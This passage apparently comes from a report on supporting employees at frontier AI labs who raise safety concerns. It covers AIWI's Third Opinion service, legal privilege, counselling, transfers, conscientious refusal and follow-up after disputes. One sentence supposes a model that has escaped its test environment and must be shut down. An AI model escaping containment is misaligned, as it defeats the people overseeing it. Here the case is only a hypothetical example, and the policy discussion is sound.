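In AIWI's example, an employee called Tom wants to know whether his lab should publish its test results. AIWI rewrites his question as general ones about when labs should publish results and what other labs have done. Experts can answer these without knowing anything about Tom's employer. The evaluation engineer could ask which signs show that a hacking test stopped too early.

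The answers in Tom's example take three weeks, which would be too late for the engineer's launch. AIWI says it can try to go faster but can't promise to find an expert. It doesn't store email addresses, so it can't send notifications, and it deletes everything after 21 days of inactivity. Users therefore need to log in every few days. They should not use a work computer or their usual network. AIWI also suggests rewriting the question with a language model on their own computer to disguise their writing style.

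When the answer to an employee's question depends on confidential results, it is better to start with a lawyer, who can bring in a technical expert under legal privilege. This protects their communications from a later court demand. Where the law allows, AIWI will introduce the lawyer to experts it has already found.

AIWI's *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns* shows that it still offered Third Opinion in July 2026. AIWI's founder was still campaigning for whistleblower law in August, in the article by Sayidali and colleagues. AIWI does not appear to have published how many people have used Third Opinion or whether the answers helped them.

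### What a lab could offer

Labs could do several things that nonprofits can't, because they control the employee's work. Most of the ideas are plausible but untested.

| Offer | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Moral distress consultation | Consultants in hospitals value it, but studies of ethics discussions and consultation have mixed results |
| Treatment for moral injury | Randomised trials in veterans with PTSD, with benefits that may not last |
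| Time with an outside counsellor | A proposal; the veterans' trials don't show that it would help after a work dispute |
| Reassignment without penalty | A proposal |
| Conscientious refusal | Legal precedents, but no good evidence about its effect on distress |
| Contact after a dispute closes | A proposal |

A counsellor can help only if the employee is allowed to explain the problem. The lab could pay for a fixed number of sessions during working hours, choose a counsellor who doesn't report to it, and state in writing that confidentiality agreements permit the employee to describe the dispute. It could still forbid sharing details such as model weights or working attack methods, which a counsellor doesn't need.

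A transfer would let the engineer leave a project without leaving the company. In the earlier example, resigning would cost the engineer $600,000 in unvested shares, while a transfer could let them keep vesting. The Swedish hospital staff who had left a post reported less distress than those who had considered leaving but stayed, which is weak evidence that a transfer might help. But a manager could also use a transfer to get rid of a critic, so it should happen only at the employee's request, with the same pay and grade and a right to return.

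### Refusing a task on grounds of conscience

Conscientious refusal means declining a particular task on moral grounds while staying in the job. The law already protects some refusals. California Labor Code section 1102.5 forbids employers from punishing someone for refusing to take part in illegal activity, so the engineer in version A could refuse to help skip a legally required test. The section would not protect a refusal in version C, where the launch is lawful.

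Some other professions give more protection to staff who refuse work on moral grounds. Since 1973, American federal law has protected staff at many health institutions who refuse, for religious or moral reasons, to assist with abortions or sterilisations. The military is stricter. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court held that conscientious objectors must oppose war in general, not just one particular war. An engineer who objects to a single launch resembles someone who objects to a single war, so a lab that let the engineer refuse to work on that launch would be more generous than the military.

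A workable rule would let employees refuse their own part in the work but not block the launch. An engineer could refuse to sign a test report, but would have to give notice and hand over their notes. Nobody could stop work during an emergency, such as the shutdown of a model that had escaped its test environment. A researcher who objects to training any frontier model couldn't expect to keep a job training them, though the lab might find them another role.

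The main drawback of refusing a task is that someone else will probably do it. If a manager can hand it to a more compliant colleague, the refusal may ease one person's conscience without making the launch safer. The lab should therefore record the refusal and its reasons in the document that the final decision-maker signs. Colleagues asked to take over should also see this record and have the same right to refuse.

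### After the dispute closes

The nurses in Epstein and Delgado's example stayed distressed after their patient left because nobody had acknowledged their concern. A short conversation after a dispute might prevent some of this distress and would also help the lab notice retaliation, which can take months to appear. OpenAI's follow-up, as AIWI describes it, doesn't cover safety concerns.

A lab could have someone outside the employee's management line contact them one month after a safety dispute and again at six months, around the next performance review. This person would ask whether the employee understood the decision, whether the company had done what it promised, and whether the employee's work or treatment had changed. The employee should be free to decline, since some people will want to forget the dispute. If the employee reports no longer being invited to meetings, the contact person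 needs the authority to find out why.
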